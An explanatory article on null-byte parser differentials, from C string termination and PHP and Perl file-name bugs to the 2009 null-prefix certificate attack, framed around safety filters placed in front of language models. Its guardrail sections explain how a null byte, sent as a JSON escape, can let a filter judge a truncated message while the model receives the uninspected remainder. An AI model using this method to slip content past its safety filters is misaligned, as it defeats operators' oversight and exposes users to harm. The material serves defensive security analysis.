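# Null bytes and mismatched readings: when a safety filter and a language model read different strings

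## Null bytes, string endings and filters in front of language models

A null byte is a byte with the value zero. Programmers also call it NUL and write it `\0` in source code. It is character zero in ASCII and Unicode, and it prints nothing. On punched paper tape, a null was a stretch without holes, and teleprinter systems sent nulls as padding while the carriage returned to the start of a line. In the C programming language, which dates from the early 1970s, a null byte marks the end of a piece of text.

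Many other languages treat a null as ordinary data. When a program that ends strings at a null exchanges text with one that doesn't, the two can read different strings from the same bytes. Security researchers have published flaws of this type since the late 1990s, most of them in file names and web software. The same problem can now arise with large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because operators often put a safety filter in front of them, a separate check that reads each message and decides whether to pass it on. The filter's decision applies to the text it read, but the software between the filter and the model determines whether the model receives the same text.

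### Two ways to mark the end of a text

A computer stores text in memory as a row of bytes, with other data directly after it, so every program needs a convention for where the text ends. A null-terminated string ends at the first null byte, which has the value zero. A C function such as `strlen` finds the string's length by counting the bytes before that null byte. A length-counted string is stored with its length, and a program reads that many bytes, even if some of them are null.

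Both conventions made sense when memory was scarce. Pascal strings, an early length-counted format, stored the count in a single byte, which limited a string to 255 characters. A terminator also takes one byte but sets no limit on length. Dennis Ritchie, the designer of C, chose the terminator to avoid that limit and because keeping a count had seemed less convenient in practice. As a result, a null-terminated string cannot contain a null, since any null marks its end, while a length-counted string can contain any byte.

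Take an 11-byte file name made of the word "report", a null byte and then ".pdf":

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte (hexadecimal) | 72 | 65 | 70 | 6F | 72 | 74 | 00 | 2E | 70 | 64 | 66 |
| Character | r | e | p | o | r | t | NUL | . | p | d | f |
| Length-counted reader | text | text | text | text | text | text | text | text | text | text | text |
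| C function | text | text | text | text | text | text | end | unread | unread | unread | unread |

The length-counted reader reads all 11 bytes, including a zero in the seventh position. The C function stops at that zero, so it reads only the word "report". The last four bytes are still in memory, but the C function doesn't read them because its convention is to treat a zero as the end of the text, so both readers are correct by their own conventions.

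(The example assumes UTF-8, the usual encoding for text on the web, in which only the null character produces a zero byte. In UTF-16, which spends two bytes on each of these letters, half the bytes of plain English text are zero. Software that uses UTF-16 with terminators needs a two-byte zero as its end mark.)

Errors can arise when text passes from code that stores a string's length to code that reads until it finds a null. This happens often, because languages that store lengths frequently call C code to open files or communicate with the operating system. Many modern string libraries, including the standard one for C++, store a length and also keep a null after the last character, so that they can pass the text to a C function without copying it. The C function receives the address of the first byte but not the length. With ordinary text this does no harm, because the added null marks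 the same end as the stored length. The two readings differ only when the text itself contains a null, which people almost never type. That is probably one reason such faults can remain in working software for years.

### Inspected text and delivered text

Computer scientists call the general phenomenon a parser differential. A parser is the part of a program that turns raw input into something the rest of the program can use. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, apply the term when two or more parsers interpret the same input differently. They add that each component may look free of bugs, and that the differences are hard to find because parsing code is hard to separate from the large code base around it and because it is hard to prove that two parsers are equivalent.

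Momot, Bratus and colleagues distinguish parser differentials from what they call insufficient recognition, where the checking code cannot validate what the program assumes about its input. The distinction is useful for safety filters because a filter can misjudge a text it read correctly, or correctly judge a text that differs from the one the program behind it will act on.

To state the second failure precisely, let x be the raw input, F(x) the inspected text, which the filter reads, and M(x) the delivered text, which the model or other program behind the filter reads. The filter applies a rule v that returns "allow" or "block", so the system acts on v(F(x)). The operator wants to know v(M(x)), the verdict that the same rule would give on the delivered text.

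If F(x) = M(x), the two verdicts are the same. They may both be wrong, because v can make mistakes, but at least the mistake is about the right text. Now suppose the filter stops at the first null and the program behind it does not. Let p be any text without a null, and s any text at all. For the input made of p, a null and s:

F(x) = p

M(x) = p, then the null, then s

The verdict v(F(x)) is v(p), so s has no influence on it. Meanwhile, M(x) can be any text that begins with p followed by a null byte. One "allow" therefore covers an unlimited number of delivered texts, and unless v ignores everything after p, it would have blocked some of them if it had read them in full. Improving v does not help, because even a v that judges p perfectly receives no information about s.

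A difference between F(x) and M(x) does not necessarily make the verdict wrong. For example, a filter might change every message to lower case before comparing it with a word list. The text it inspects then differs from the delivered text on nearly every message, but its verdicts still apply because the rule ignores capitals. Strictly, an operator only needs v(F(x)) = v(M(x)) for every x, and making the strings identical is the simplest way to ensure this. It is sometimes possible to prove that a particular difference is harmless for a short hand-written rule, but rarely for a trained classifier with millions of parameters.

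### When the filter reads less, and when the program does

The 11-byte file name can cause an error whether the filter or the program stops at the null byte. If a filter written in C sits in front of a program that counts lengths, the filter reads only "report" while the program reads all 11 bytes, so ".pdf" goes through uninspected. If the conventions are swapped, the filter reads all 11 bytes while the program reads only "report". A filter that accepts only names ending in ".pdf" would then accept this one, and the program would open a file without that ending.

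In some published flaws the filter reads the shorter string, and in others the application does. MITRE's *CWE-626*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, gives the example of a pattern check that database commands could get past if they came after a null byte. CIRCL's *Null Byte Interaction Error (Poison Null Byte)* (2007), a vulnerability-database page that is still growing, describes an October 2026 flaw in a Perl web component, in which a filter could check a web path in full while the application acted on a shorter one.

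When the filter and the model read different strings, how reliable the filter's verdict is depends on which of them reads the shorter string and on the kind of rule the filter applies. The table assumes that the shorter string is the beginning of the longer one, as it is when a null byte cuts a text off.

| Rule | Filter reads less than the program | Program reads less than the filter |
|---|---|---|
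| Block if a listed word occurs anywhere | "Block" holds for the delivered text; "allow" may not | "Allow" holds for the delivered text; "block" may be a false alarm |
| Allow only if the text has a required ending | Neither verdict is sure to hold | Neither verdict is sure to hold |
| Allow or block on the score of a trained classifier | Neither verdict is sure to hold | Neither verdict is sure to hold |

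The top row holds because if a long text contains no listed word, neither does its beginning, so a word-list filter that reads too much can err only by blocking too much. This doesn't apply to a filter that checks the ending, because cutting a text always gives it a new one. Many filters for language models are classifiers, which score the text as a whole, so adding or removing words can push the score either way. An operator who knows only that such a filter reads at least as much as the model therefore lacks the guarantee that a word list would give.

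### The path of a message through a guarded deployment

Papers on language models usually call such a filter a guardrail. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), defines guardrails as external mechanisms that monitor and control a model's interactions without altering the model. It sorts them by the stage at which they work. A pre-processing guardrail checks the user's input before it reaches the model, an intra-processing guardrail uses the model's internal state while the model computes, and a post-processing guardrail checks the answer before it reaches the user. Some guardrails are fixed rules. Others are guard models, which are trained models usually smaller than the one they protect.

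The survey also gives a formal condition for failure. The model receives a prompt P and produces a response R = LLM(P). The guardrail assesses P and returns "allow" or "block", and a refusal replaces the response if it returns "block". An attack succeeds only if the guardrail allows P and the response to P is harmful. Using P for both the guardrail's input and the model's input assumes that F(x) = M(x), which is a fair simplification in a survey that compares how well guardrails judge the text they are given. Without that assumption, the guardrail assesses F(x) and the response is LLM(M(x)), so a harmful exchange can get through even when the guardrail judges F(x) correctly.

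In a real deployment the two texts come out of a chain of separate programs. Arrangements vary, but a typical message travels like this:

1. The user's software packs the message into JSON, a plain-text format for structured data that most web services use.
2. The operator's application decodes the JSON and gets a string, nearly always a length-counted one. It may trim the string or join it to earlier turns of the conversation.
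3. The application sends a copy to the guardrail. If the guardrail runs as a separate service, the copy goes through another round of encoding and decoding. If it is a guard model, it has its own tokenizer and its own limit on length.
4. Once the guardrail allows the message, a chat template sets it into a fixed layout, with markers that separate the user's words from the operator's instructions.
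5. A tokenizer cuts the result into tokens, the numbered units that a language model processes. What becomes of a null byte at this step differs from one tokenizer to another.
6. The model receives the numbers and computes a response. It never handles the bytes themselves.
7. The application writes the message, the verdict and the response to a log, which people consult later if something has gone wrong.

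Mismatches arise after the fork at step 3, because any earlier change affects both copies of the message. If the application's JSON decoder were to cut a text at a null, the user would lose part of the message, but the guardrail and the model would still receive the same text. After the fork, the copies pass through different code, often written by different developers in different languages, and a cut to one copy doesn't affect the other.

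The fork affects the three kinds of guardrail unequally. An intra-processing guardrail works on numbers that the model has computed from M(x), so it has no separate input string to misread. For a post-processing guardrail, the same analysis applies one step later, with x as the model's response and M(x) as what the user's screen displays or the next program reads.

Null bytes can also truncate logs. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page in another vulnerability database, includes a flaw in Apache's logging library log4net, in which a null in the logged text ended the debug record and silently dropped everything after it. In a deployment with a guardrail, an investigator reading such a log would see a third version of the message, shorter than the one the guardrail or the model had read.

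It may seem odd that a null byte would get into a chat message at all. JSON makes it easy. Under the JSON standard a string may not contain raw control characters, and the null is one of them, but any such character may appear as an escape sequence, a run of visible characters that stands for it. The escape for the null is `\u0000`. The file name from the earlier example looks like this in JSON:

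`"report\u0000.pdf"`

There are 16 characters between the quotation marks: six for "report", six for the escape and four for ".pdf". None of them is a zero byte. A JSON decoder replaces the escape with the single character it stands for, which gives the 11-byte string. A C function that later receives this string reads 6 bytes of it. The length of one valid message is therefore 16, 11 or 6, depending on where in the chain it is measured.

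A null can therefore arrive in well-formed input, and an operator cannot count on the JSON decoder to reject it. A check on the raw request finds no zero byte, because none exists until the application decodes the message. MITRE's *CWE-158*, another entry in the weakness catalogue, advises developers to decode input into the application's internal form before validating it, and to make sure that nothing decodes it again.

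### The weakness in the CWE catalogue

The catalogue is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains with contributions from the security community. It classifies types of mistake, while the better-known CVE system numbers individual flaws in particular products. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 and lists 956 weaknesses.

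CWE-626, "Null Byte Interaction Error (Poison Null Byte)", is the closest match to the file-name example. It covers products that mishandle null bytes when passing data between different representations or components. MITRE explains that standard C libraries treat a null byte as the end of a string while Perl and PHP do not, and that the error appears when Perl or PHP calls C code.

CWE-158, "Improper Neutralization of Null Byte or NUL Character", places the fault in a component that takes input from upstream and passes it downstream without neutralizing the nulls in it. MITRE notes that a null may cause a product to treat its input as finished too early, and that whatever follows the null may then bypass validation.

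MITRE's CWE-436, "Interpretation Conflict", describes a weakness that can occur with or without a null byte: product A handles inputs or steps differently from product B, and A then acts incorrectly because of a wrong assumption about B's state. MITRE says the weakness generally appears in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries that predict how a client or server will act and use that prediction to pass, block or change its traffic. A guardrail is this kind of intermediary. One of the entry's examples is a 1998 paper on network intrusion detection, which found that operating systems varied so widely in their handling of unusual packets that a monitoring device often could not determine how the machine behind it would interpret them.

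The catalogue arranges its entries as a tree. CWE-626 sits under both CWE-436 and an entry on input terminators. CWE-158 sits under CWE-138, which covers special elements in general, although MITRE notes that CWE-158 can play a part in interpretation errors. CWE-436 belongs under CWE-435, "Improper Interaction Between Multiple Correctly-Behaving Entities", a name that matches Ali and Smith's point about components that look free of bugs when examined individually. In version 5.0, CWE-436 also has a child entry, CWE-1471, "Insufficiently Controlled Parser Differential". Momot and colleagues had earlier proposed reworking the CWE so that weaknesses in input handling would become findings that developers could act on.

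For a guardrail and a model, CWE-436 is the most useful of these entries because it still applies when something other than a null byte, such as a length limit, causes the mismatch. The null-byte entries have the advantage of documented cases, though CIRCL lists only 13 vulnerabilities under CWE-626. MITRE attributes the small number to the null byte being a design limitation, which usually gets no CVE number of its own and mainly widens the reach of another flaw. The low count is therefore weak evidence that the mismatch is rare.

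The phrase "poison null byte" in the title of CWE-626 can mislead readers of older sources, because it first meant a different bug. *The poisoned NUL byte* (Kirch, 1998), a post to the Bugtraq security mailing list, reported that a one-byte overrun was enough to gain full control of a machine running the Linux file server of the time. The cause was an old version of the C library. Evans (2014) explains that the program wrote a null byte just past the memory set aside for the current function. On the Intel i386 processors of the day, that zero replaced the lowest byte of a saved address, which eventually led to the attacker's code running. Evans recalls that people were surprised such a small error could compromise a process.

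In Kirch's bug, a program writes a null byte in the wrong place, and no second reader is involved. According to MITRE, the term now usually refers to the mismatch between C and languages such as Perl and PHP, but the older sense is still in use. Evans wrote about a new case of it, in which glibc, the C library on most Linux systems, wrote a null byte one position too far.

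## File names in Perl and PHP, 1999 to 2026

Web programmers learned of the mismatch in September 1999 from *Phrack*, an online magazine for hackers. Many websites then relied on CGI scripts, small programs that a web server starts to answer a request, and Perl was a common language for them. A hacker called rain.forest.puppy, or rfp, had been auditing such scripts and began testing how Perl handled odd input. Most of it did nothing spectacular, rfp (1999) wrote in *PERL CGI Problems*, but one test revealed the mismatch.

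The test script took a word from the visitor, added ".db" and opened the file with that name. For the word "rfp", it opened rfp.db. If the visitor put a null at the end of the word, which a browser can send as `%00`, Perl built a seven-byte name: "rfp", the null and ".db". Perl treated the null as an ordinary character, but the operating system's file functions followed the C convention, stopped at the null and looked for a file called "rfp".

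The script never tested the name against a rule, but adding an ending served the same purpose, because the programmer could then assume that the script opened only database files. rfp had come across many scripts that added ".html" in the same way. Perl kept the whole string, including the ending, but the operating system read only the part before the null byte. An explicit test of the extension would not have caught this either, because Perl would have found ".db" at the end of its seven-byte string, while the operating system would still have used the shorter name.

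Exact comparisons have the same problem. rfp imagined a script that lets junior administrators change any password except that of "root", the main account on a Unix machine. Perl treats "root" followed by a null as different from "root", but the C code that later receives the string treats them as the same. The article also describes the reverse case within Perl itself, where the test for whether a file exists stopped at the null but the function that opened the file did not.

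rfp's advice was to delete every null from the input. That left the job to the author of each script, and the language stayed as it was.

### From Perl to PHP

A month later, a user named kerb (1999) reported the same problem to the developers of PHP, another language for web pages. kerb had sent a script the name "John Q. Public" with a null after "John", and the page's greeting showed only "John". In November 2000, andbe611 (2000) reported in *POST/GET* that a script in PHP 4.0.3 received only "hello" when sent "hello", a null and "world". The project closed that report two weeks later, and later versions of PHP pass the whole text to the script, including the null.

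When PHP cut form input at a null byte on arrival, losing the rest of the name was a bug, but the script and the operating system had the same short string. Once PHP let the full text through, the cut came after the script's check, so a script could check eleven bytes and then open a file whose name had six. Preserving the input was still the right choice, since text can legitimately contain a null.

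The file name is cut short later because PHP, like Perl, relies on C for its file functions, as PHP's manual page *Null bytes related issues* warns. When a script calls `fopen()`, PHP eventually passes the name to a C function such as `open()`, which does not use the length PHP has stored.

### Four years to a repair

In *file_exists() silently truncates after a null byte*, djcapelis (2006) reported on 18 December that PHP's file_exists() returned true when only the part of the name before the null byte matched a file. djcapelis suggested raising an error instead, because truncation "will *always* produce the wrong result". The report stayed among the feature requests until June 2010. In May of that year, Andrew van der Stock had repeated the test on the newer versions 5.2.11 and 5.3.1 and found the fault in both. The developers added van der Stock's test to PHP's test suite and marked it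 as expected to fail.

The PHP project added the fix to its code on 18 November 2010, three years and eleven months after the report and eleven years after kerb's message, and shipped it in PHP 5.3.4. The flaw's official number, CVE-2006-7243, uses the year of the report, although the project only attached it in December 2010. NVD's *CVE-2006-7243*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an attacker who places a safe file extension after the null to get around access restrictions. INCIBE's *CVE-2006-7243* (2011) gives the flaw a medium severity of 5.0 out of 10, but Global Security Mag's *Vigil@nce* (2010) lists 40 file functions that shared it.

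The discussion before the repair explains some of the delay. Rasmus Lerdorf, who created PHP, first wanted to pass the length of each path through all the functions that open files. Lerdorf (2010), in *Adding path_len to all stream functions in trunk*, conceded that this would break binary compatibility in the 5.3 series, meaning that add-ons compiled for earlier 5.3 releases might stop working. Another developer pointed out that the operating system would not accept a length anyway. Lerdorf then wrote a patch that put a small test into one function after another:

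`if (strlen(filename) != filename_len)`

The left side is the length as C counts it, and the right side is the length PHP has stored. For the 11-byte name made of "report", a null and ".pdf", these are 6 and 11, so the function rejects it. The test takes little computation and needs no list of suspicious names, because it compares the two readings directly.

One colleague called the patch a kludge, since a programmer could easily forget to add the check somewhere. Lerdorf agreed but said PHP had no central place where one check would catch every case. Stanislav Malyshev proposed a new parameter type for strings without nulls, so that PHP would reject a path containing a null before the function's code ran. PHP later added such a type, but programmers still had to apply it to each function.

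The colleague was right to worry. In the first half of 2011 a developer deleted part of the repair while regenerating some of PHP's core code, and another developer restored it that June. In April 2015 PHP developers added missing checks in several extensions. A month later thoger (2015), a reviewer at Red Hat, found that the developers had protected the functions that load a web document but not the ones that save it. In January 2019 the user 64796c6e69 (2019) showed that `SplFileInfo`, a built-in class for handling files, still dropped everything after a null byte.

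### An error, a warning or silence

PHP functions have since reacted to null bytes in three main ways, according to *The nul byte and PHP strings* (dams, 2026), an article published by the makers of Exakat, a PHP code analysis tool.

Some functions throw a `ValueError`, which stops the program unless the surrounding code catches it. This is now standard for file names and paths, and it has spread to other kinds of text. A recent example is `putenv()`, which sets an environment variable. PHP Changed Behaviors' *putenv() Rejects NUL Bytes In The Assignment* shows that the function used to keep the part before the null and return "true" to indicate success. It has thrown an error since PHP 8.6, released in November 2026.

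Other PHP functions issue a warning and let the script continue. If a script passes `header()` a value containing a null byte, for example, PHP omits that header from the response. Nothing reads a shortened value, but a programmer who has turned warnings off may not notice that the header is missing.

The third group truncates silently, which dams considers the dangerous reaction. The example is `proc_open()`, which starts another program. In PHP 8.6.0 it runs the command up to the null byte and omits the rest without an error or a warning. It does reject a null byte in the argument that sets the command's working directory. A developer who reads in the change log that `proc_open()` now rejects null bytes could easily assume this includes the command.

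The sorting is not quite complete, because one new function for parsing web addresses instead returns `NULL`, PHP's empty value, which a caller can ignore even more easily than a warning.

### What an error costs

dams came to the subject through a program that broke. Exakat had run without trouble from the command line until its author switched to PHP 8.6, when it stopped with an uncaught `ValueError` from `SQLite3::escapeString()`. This function prepares text for a database query. Its argument has nothing to do with files, but PHP's source code declares it with the type meant for paths, and that type rejects nulls. The official upgrade notes for 8.6 had no entry for SQLite3 at all. (The article's own table lists this function under PHP 8.0, so the date of the change is uncertain. The break came with the move to 8.6.)

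Code that catches exceptions can also miss a `ValueError`. PHP classes it as an error rather than an exception, so a block that catches every `Exception` doesn't catch it. dams gives the example of a web page that looks up a file by a name in the address. A request with a null in the name used to return a "not found" page, but with PHP 8.6 it can cause a server error.

PHP's developers had fought over exactly this case six years earlier. The function was `is_file()`, which reports whether a name belongs to an existing file. Its response to a name with a null inside has changed five times:

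| PHP version | Response of `is_file()` |
|---|---|
| Before 5.3.4 | Answers for the part before the null |
| From 5.3.4 | Returns false |
| From 5.4 | Warns and, by default, returns `NULL` |
| 8.0.0 | Throws a `ValueError` |
| From 8.0.1 | Returns false |
| From 8.6 | Throws a `ValueError` |

In December 2020, Norbert (2020), a maintainer of Aimeos, complained to the developers' mailing list about the new error in PHP 8.0.0. Aimeos used one line of code to reject a file name if `is_file()` returned false. To keep the same behaviour under both PHP 7 and PHP 8, it would need a longer block that also caught the error. Some of the project's tests were already failing.

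Then another developer noticed that the old line had never worked for these names. PHP 7 returned `NULL`, but the line tested for exactly `false`, so Aimeos had been accepting the names it meant to reject. Nikita Popov, one of PHP's main developers at the time, saw this as a clear point in favour of PHP 8, which at least made the mistake obvious. This is a good argument against returning `NULL`, but a weaker one for throwing an error, because returning `false` would have made the Aimeos line work as its author intended.

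Malyshev, who had put most of the null checks into PHP, argued for returning false. He reasoned that a string containing a null cannot name a file, so "false" is the correct answer, and that an error would drive programmers to write wrappers around the function to restore the old behaviour. Christian Schneider described a website that automated scanners bombarded with null bytes, where the only consistent way to avoid the messages had been to discard all input containing them, except uploaded files. Another participant disagreed, holding that a program which passes unchecked input to `is_file()` ought to fail early and visibly, since the missing validation is a bigger problem than the crash. Another asked why nobody had minded the warning for eight years, though a user had objected to both the message and the `NULL` in June 2018, in PHP's *file_exists() misleading error message*.

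Malyshev's side won for a while. From PHP 8.0.1 through 8.5, `is_file()` returned false for a file name containing a null. The test that van der Stock wrote for the 2006 report, *bug39863.phpt*, is still part of PHP 8.4, and it expects false for the name of an existing file followed by a null and a made-up ending. dams writes that `file_exists()` in 8.5 still checked the shortened name, but given that test, this looks like a mistake. PHP 8.6 brought the error back for `is_file()` and other functions. PHP.Watch's *PHP 8.6.0beta1* lists 18 functions that now throw a `ValueError` when a file name contains a null.

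The two sides in 2020 agreed that `is_file()` must not truncate. For a function that only returns true or false, returning false already prevents a mismatch between the checked name and the opened one. An error mainly helps a programmer find the careless call, which is useful, but it also lets a stranger trigger the error by adding a null byte to a request. The case for an error is much stronger with a function like `proc_open()`, which acts on the shortened text. There the old behaviour causes the harm, and a program that depends on it is probably already doing something its author didn't intend.

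In March 2013 Urban (2013) proposed that Perl raise a fatal error when a file name contains a null. The version adopted that August, which Cook (2013) describes in *safesyscalls*, instead makes the call fail with the ordinary "no such file" code, so scripts that already handled missing files needed no new code. Cook had to allow a null at the end of a name because several existing modules added one. A null can no longer be used to hide an extension, but the name Perl holds can still be one byte longer than the name C reads.

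The change also did not cover Perl's file tests, which include the existence check in rfp's article. When developers extended the checks to these tests, compatibility with existing programs became an issue again. In February 2018 a module's test suite failed on the development version of Perl because the module passed strings with nulls to a file test to find out whether they were file names or data. The developers kept the new checks and told the module's author to change the module.

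PHP's developers have continued to add the null check one function at a time. `parse_str()`, which splits the query part of a web address into variables, silently ignored everything after a raw null until PHP 8.6, according to PHP Changed Behaviors' *parse_str() Rejects NUL Bytes In The Query String*. A proposal to add the check to a group of PostgreSQL functions in PHP 8.7 was still open in late November 2026.

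## Website certificates in 2009

In the summer of 2009, researchers showed that the mismatch between PHP scripts that checked file names and the C functions that opened the files also existed between certificate authorities and web browsers. The PHP project could repair its mismatch because the script and the C function ran on the same machine. No single project could repair both the certificate authorities' software and the browsers, because different organisations wrote and ran them.

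When a browser opens an address that begins with "https", it encrypts the traffic with a protocol called SSL or, in its newer versions, TLS. To guard against impostors, the website presents a certificate, a signed file that ties an encryption key to the site's name. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files. There were more than 200 of them by some counts, according to *PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009). An applicant sent the authority a request with the key and the site's name, and the authority checked that the applicant controlled the domain. Usually it looked up the domain's contacts in WHOIS, a public register, and emailed them to ask whether to go ahead. A request could also give a company, a department and a city, but for an ordinary certificate the authority checked only the "common name", the field that held the site's name.

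The browser checked that the certificate's signature led back to an authority on its built-in list and that the common name matched the site the user had asked for. If both checks succeeded, it showed a padlock. The browser did not check who owned the domain, so the system was secure only if the browser compared the same name that the authority had checked. Kaminsky and colleagues wrote that there were "two classes of consumer for the same sequence of bytes".

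### One name, two domains

Certificates follow the X.509 standard and use a notation called ASN.1, which stores each value as a type, a length and then that many bytes. Text in a certificate therefore has a stated length and can contain a null byte. But Marlinspike (2009) pointed out in *Null Prefix Attacks Against SSL/TLS Certificates* that most SSL software of the time handled this text as C strings and compared names with ordinary C functions.

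Suppose the owner of example.org had requested a certificate for a 28-byte name made of "www.example.com", a null byte and ".example.org". The certificate authority's software read all 28 bytes and found the registered domain, example.org, at the end, so the authority emailed that domain's owner, who approved the request. The authority ignored everything before the registered domain because a domain's owner may use any name under it. A browser that stopped at the null byte read only the first 15 bytes and accepted the certificate as valid for www.example.com, whose owner knew nothing about the request.

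If the authority is the filter, F(x) is the 28-byte name and M(x), the browser's reading, is its first 15 bytes. The authority's verdict was worthless here because the authority checked only the part of the name that the browser dropped.

An attacker with such a certificate still had to get between the user and the website, for instance by interfering with the network. The attacker could then read and change the encrypted traffic without the browser giving a warning.

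### What the researchers showed

Marlinspike presented the flaw in late July at Black Hat, a security conference, in a talk that Ristic (2009) reviewed in *Black Hat 2009 SSL Review*. The worst affected software was NSS, the security library used by Mozilla's Firefox browser, the email program Thunderbird and the chat program Pidgin. A wildcard certificate has an asterisk in its name that stands for any subdomain. If a null came directly after the asterisk, NSS read the name as an asterisk alone and matched it to every website. With other software, an attacker needed a separate certificate for each site. Cox (2009) noted in *CVE-2009-2408 firefox/nss*, Red Hat's public record of the flaw, that Marlinspike had already persuaded an authority to sign a name with a null in it.

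Kaminsky and colleagues had found the flaw independently, and showed that Internet Explorer also stopped at the null. They ran a test request and certificate through several programs. Applied to the example name, their results look like this:

| Software | Reading of the 28-byte name |
|---|---|
| OpenSSL's command-line tool | The whole name, with the null shown as an escape |
| A Perl module based on OpenSSL | Both parts joined together, without the null |
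| OpenSSL's function for fetching a common name | "www.example.com" |
| Firefox and Internet Explorer | "www.example.com" |

OpenSSL, a widely used security library, thus gave two readings by itself, depending on how a program called it.

The null was one of several mismatches in the paper. A certificate could also contain more than one common name. OpenSSL's simplest function returned only the first, Internet Explorer accepted any of them, and Firefox used only the last. An authority that checked the first name could therefore sign a certificate that Firefox would accept for a different site. OpenSSL's documentation explained how to go through all the names, but Kaminsky and colleagues had seen no program do this with the simple function. The download tool Wget was among the programs that treated the name it returned as the only one.

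Programs could even differ on which field they treated as the common name. The standard label for that field is 2.5.4.3. Internet Explorer also accepted labels in which the last number had leading zeros, or was so large that it overflowed 64-bit arithmetic and came out as 3. Other software didn't treat these fields as common names, so an authority that ignored unfamiliar fields might have signed a name it had never checked.

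Another mismatch came from OpenSSL's printed output, which some authorities might read instead of the certificate's underlying structure. OpenSSL's default mode, unlike three other modes, did not escape the characters that separated fields, so a company name could include text that looked like a common name.

### The repair

Cox opened Red Hat's record on 8 July, working from Kaminsky's forthcoming paper, and lifted the embargo on 30 July, the morning after the talks. The flaw in Mozilla's software is CVE-2009-2408. NSS 3.12.3 repaired it by correcting how the library escaped special characters in names and by escaping website names when converting them to null-terminated strings. Escaping turns the null into visible characters, so a C function reads the name to its end, and the result no longer equals "www.example.com". Unlike Lerdorf's test in PHP, the NSS repair keeps the name and makes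 both readers process all of it.

Mozilla (2009) published its advisory on 1 August and rated the flaw critical. Firefox 3.0.13 and 3.5 fixed it, as did new versions of Thunderbird and the SeaMonkey browser. Firefox relied on SSL to protect its own updates, so an attacker could have used the flaw to deliver a malicious update. Mozilla advised worried users of older versions to download Firefox 3.5 from its website and, on Windows, to check that the installer carried Mozilla's signature.

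INCIBE's *CVE-2009-2408* (2009) gives the flaw a medium score of 5.9 out of 10 and classifies it under CWE-295, "Improper Certificate Validation". So CIRCL's short list under CWE-626 probably leaves out one of the best-known null-byte mismatches.

Kaminsky and colleagues described responsibility for repairs as "smeared" across browser makers, security library makers and certificate authorities. For the null byte, they thought the libraries certainly had to change and the other two possibly did. It was better to start with the libraries because a browser accepted certificates from every authority on its list, so one careless authority was enough for an attack. Stricter checks on new requests also did nothing about certificates that an authority had already signed. An authority could refuse a name containing a null, but perhaps could not remove the null and sign the name. The researchers assumed,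 without fully testing this, that the applicant's server could not match a certificate to its key unless the certificate closely repeated the requested name.

### Whose mistake it was

It is hard to say which implementation was at fault, although Ristic called Marlinspike's talk a story about implementation flaws. The authority read the name as the format requires and got permission from the owner of the domain it found there. The browser's C functions gave the right result for every valid website name, because these contain only letters, digits, hyphens and dots. Testing either program on valid names would have revealed nothing wrong.

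Each program's handling of the null was defensible on its own, but the combination created a vulnerability. Mozilla's advisory calls the null an invalid character in a host name, so the authority had grounds to refuse the request. The browser, for its part, could have used the length stored in the certificate to read the whole name, and then the authority's acceptance of the null would only have produced a useless certificate. The browser's error would also have been harmless if every authority had refused nulls, because no certificate with a valid signature would have contained one.

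### One grammar for every reader

Sassaman and Patterson later worked with three colleagues to develop a general account of such failures, which they called language-theoretic security, or LangSec. The project's website, *The Tower of Babel*, attributes much of the internet's insecurity to ad hoc input-handling code. It proposes treating all valid inputs to a program as a formal language, meaning a set of strings that a grammar defines exactly, and the input-handling code as a recogniser, which accepts the strings in that set and rejects all others.

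In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) use the null-byte certificate as an example of a "parse tree differential". They give two implementations of a standard the same input, write out how each divides it into parts, and list the differences, any of which is a potential vulnerability. Many researchers credit the idea of a parser differential to the certificate work, though rfp had described one in Perl ten years earlier.

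*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*, by Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, argues that LangSec has an advantage over hunting for single bugs because it reveals a whole group of related flaws. Marlinspike found the null-byte flaw without LangSec, but such a flaw can look like a random mistake in isolation. The other mismatches in *PKI Layer Cake* support this argument, since fixing the null-byte flaw would have left the duplicate names and the odd labels in place. These mismatches are better evidence that LangSec helps people find flaws than that it helps programmers avoid them.

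The proposal is that an input format should be no more complex than its purpose requires, and that programs exchanging data should use parsers that perform equivalent computations on it. For certificates, this would mean that authorities and browsers use one precise grammar for names and all treat any name outside it as invalid. Besides agreeing on which inputs are valid, the parsers would need to extract the same name from each one. In 2009 the authority and the browser both accepted the certificate but extracted different names from it.

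X.509 is good evidence that independent implementations of a complex format rarely agree, however precise the standard. It was supposed to use a strict set of encoding rules called DER, but Kaminsky and colleagues observed that real software tended to write something close to DER and accept much looser input. Programmers could justify this by Postel's Law, a maxim from the early internet that programs should be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. Sassaman and colleagues reply that this helps programs work together but makes parsing less consistent, which weakens security.

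The difficulty is partly mathematical. For the two simplest classes of formal language, a procedure exists that can always determine whether two grammars describe the same language. The simplest class needs only a machine with a fixed number of states, and the next allows nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, as long as the grammar is unambiguous. Beyond these classes no general procedure exists. Sassaman and colleagues place any format with a length field beyond them, because one value determines how to divide up the bytes that follow. The stored length that lets a certificate hold a null safely is thus also one of the features that make its format hard to verify. (The theorem concerns languages without a size limit. Real certificates have one, so a tester could in principle try every input on both parsers, but there are about 10^67 possible strings of 28 bytes.)

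LangSec's answer to the objection is that formats should be simpler. *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* points to the fixed-length packets of the ATM network protocol, which the simplest kind of machine can recognise, and to JSON, which allows nesting but, according to the article, little else that makes parsing hard. This is a persuasive rule for new formats, but it came too late for X.509, which every browser and certificate authority already used.

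For existing formats, Sassaman and colleagues suggest a narrower remedy, using SQL, the language of database commands, as their example. A developer defines the small part of SQL that an application needs and generates a parser for that part alone. The same approach would have stopped the null-byte attack, because the grammar of website names is simple and does not allow nulls. It would not have settled which common name counts when a certificate contains several. It also requires knowing in advance what valid input looks like, which is much harder for free text written to a language model.

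The checker can also use the same grammar as the program it protects. Several academic tools for screening database commands used a grammar that differed from the database's own. Dejector, which Robert Hansen and Patterson presented in 2005, instead took its grammar from PostgreSQL. This removed the mismatch but tied the tool to one revision of PostgreSQL's parser.

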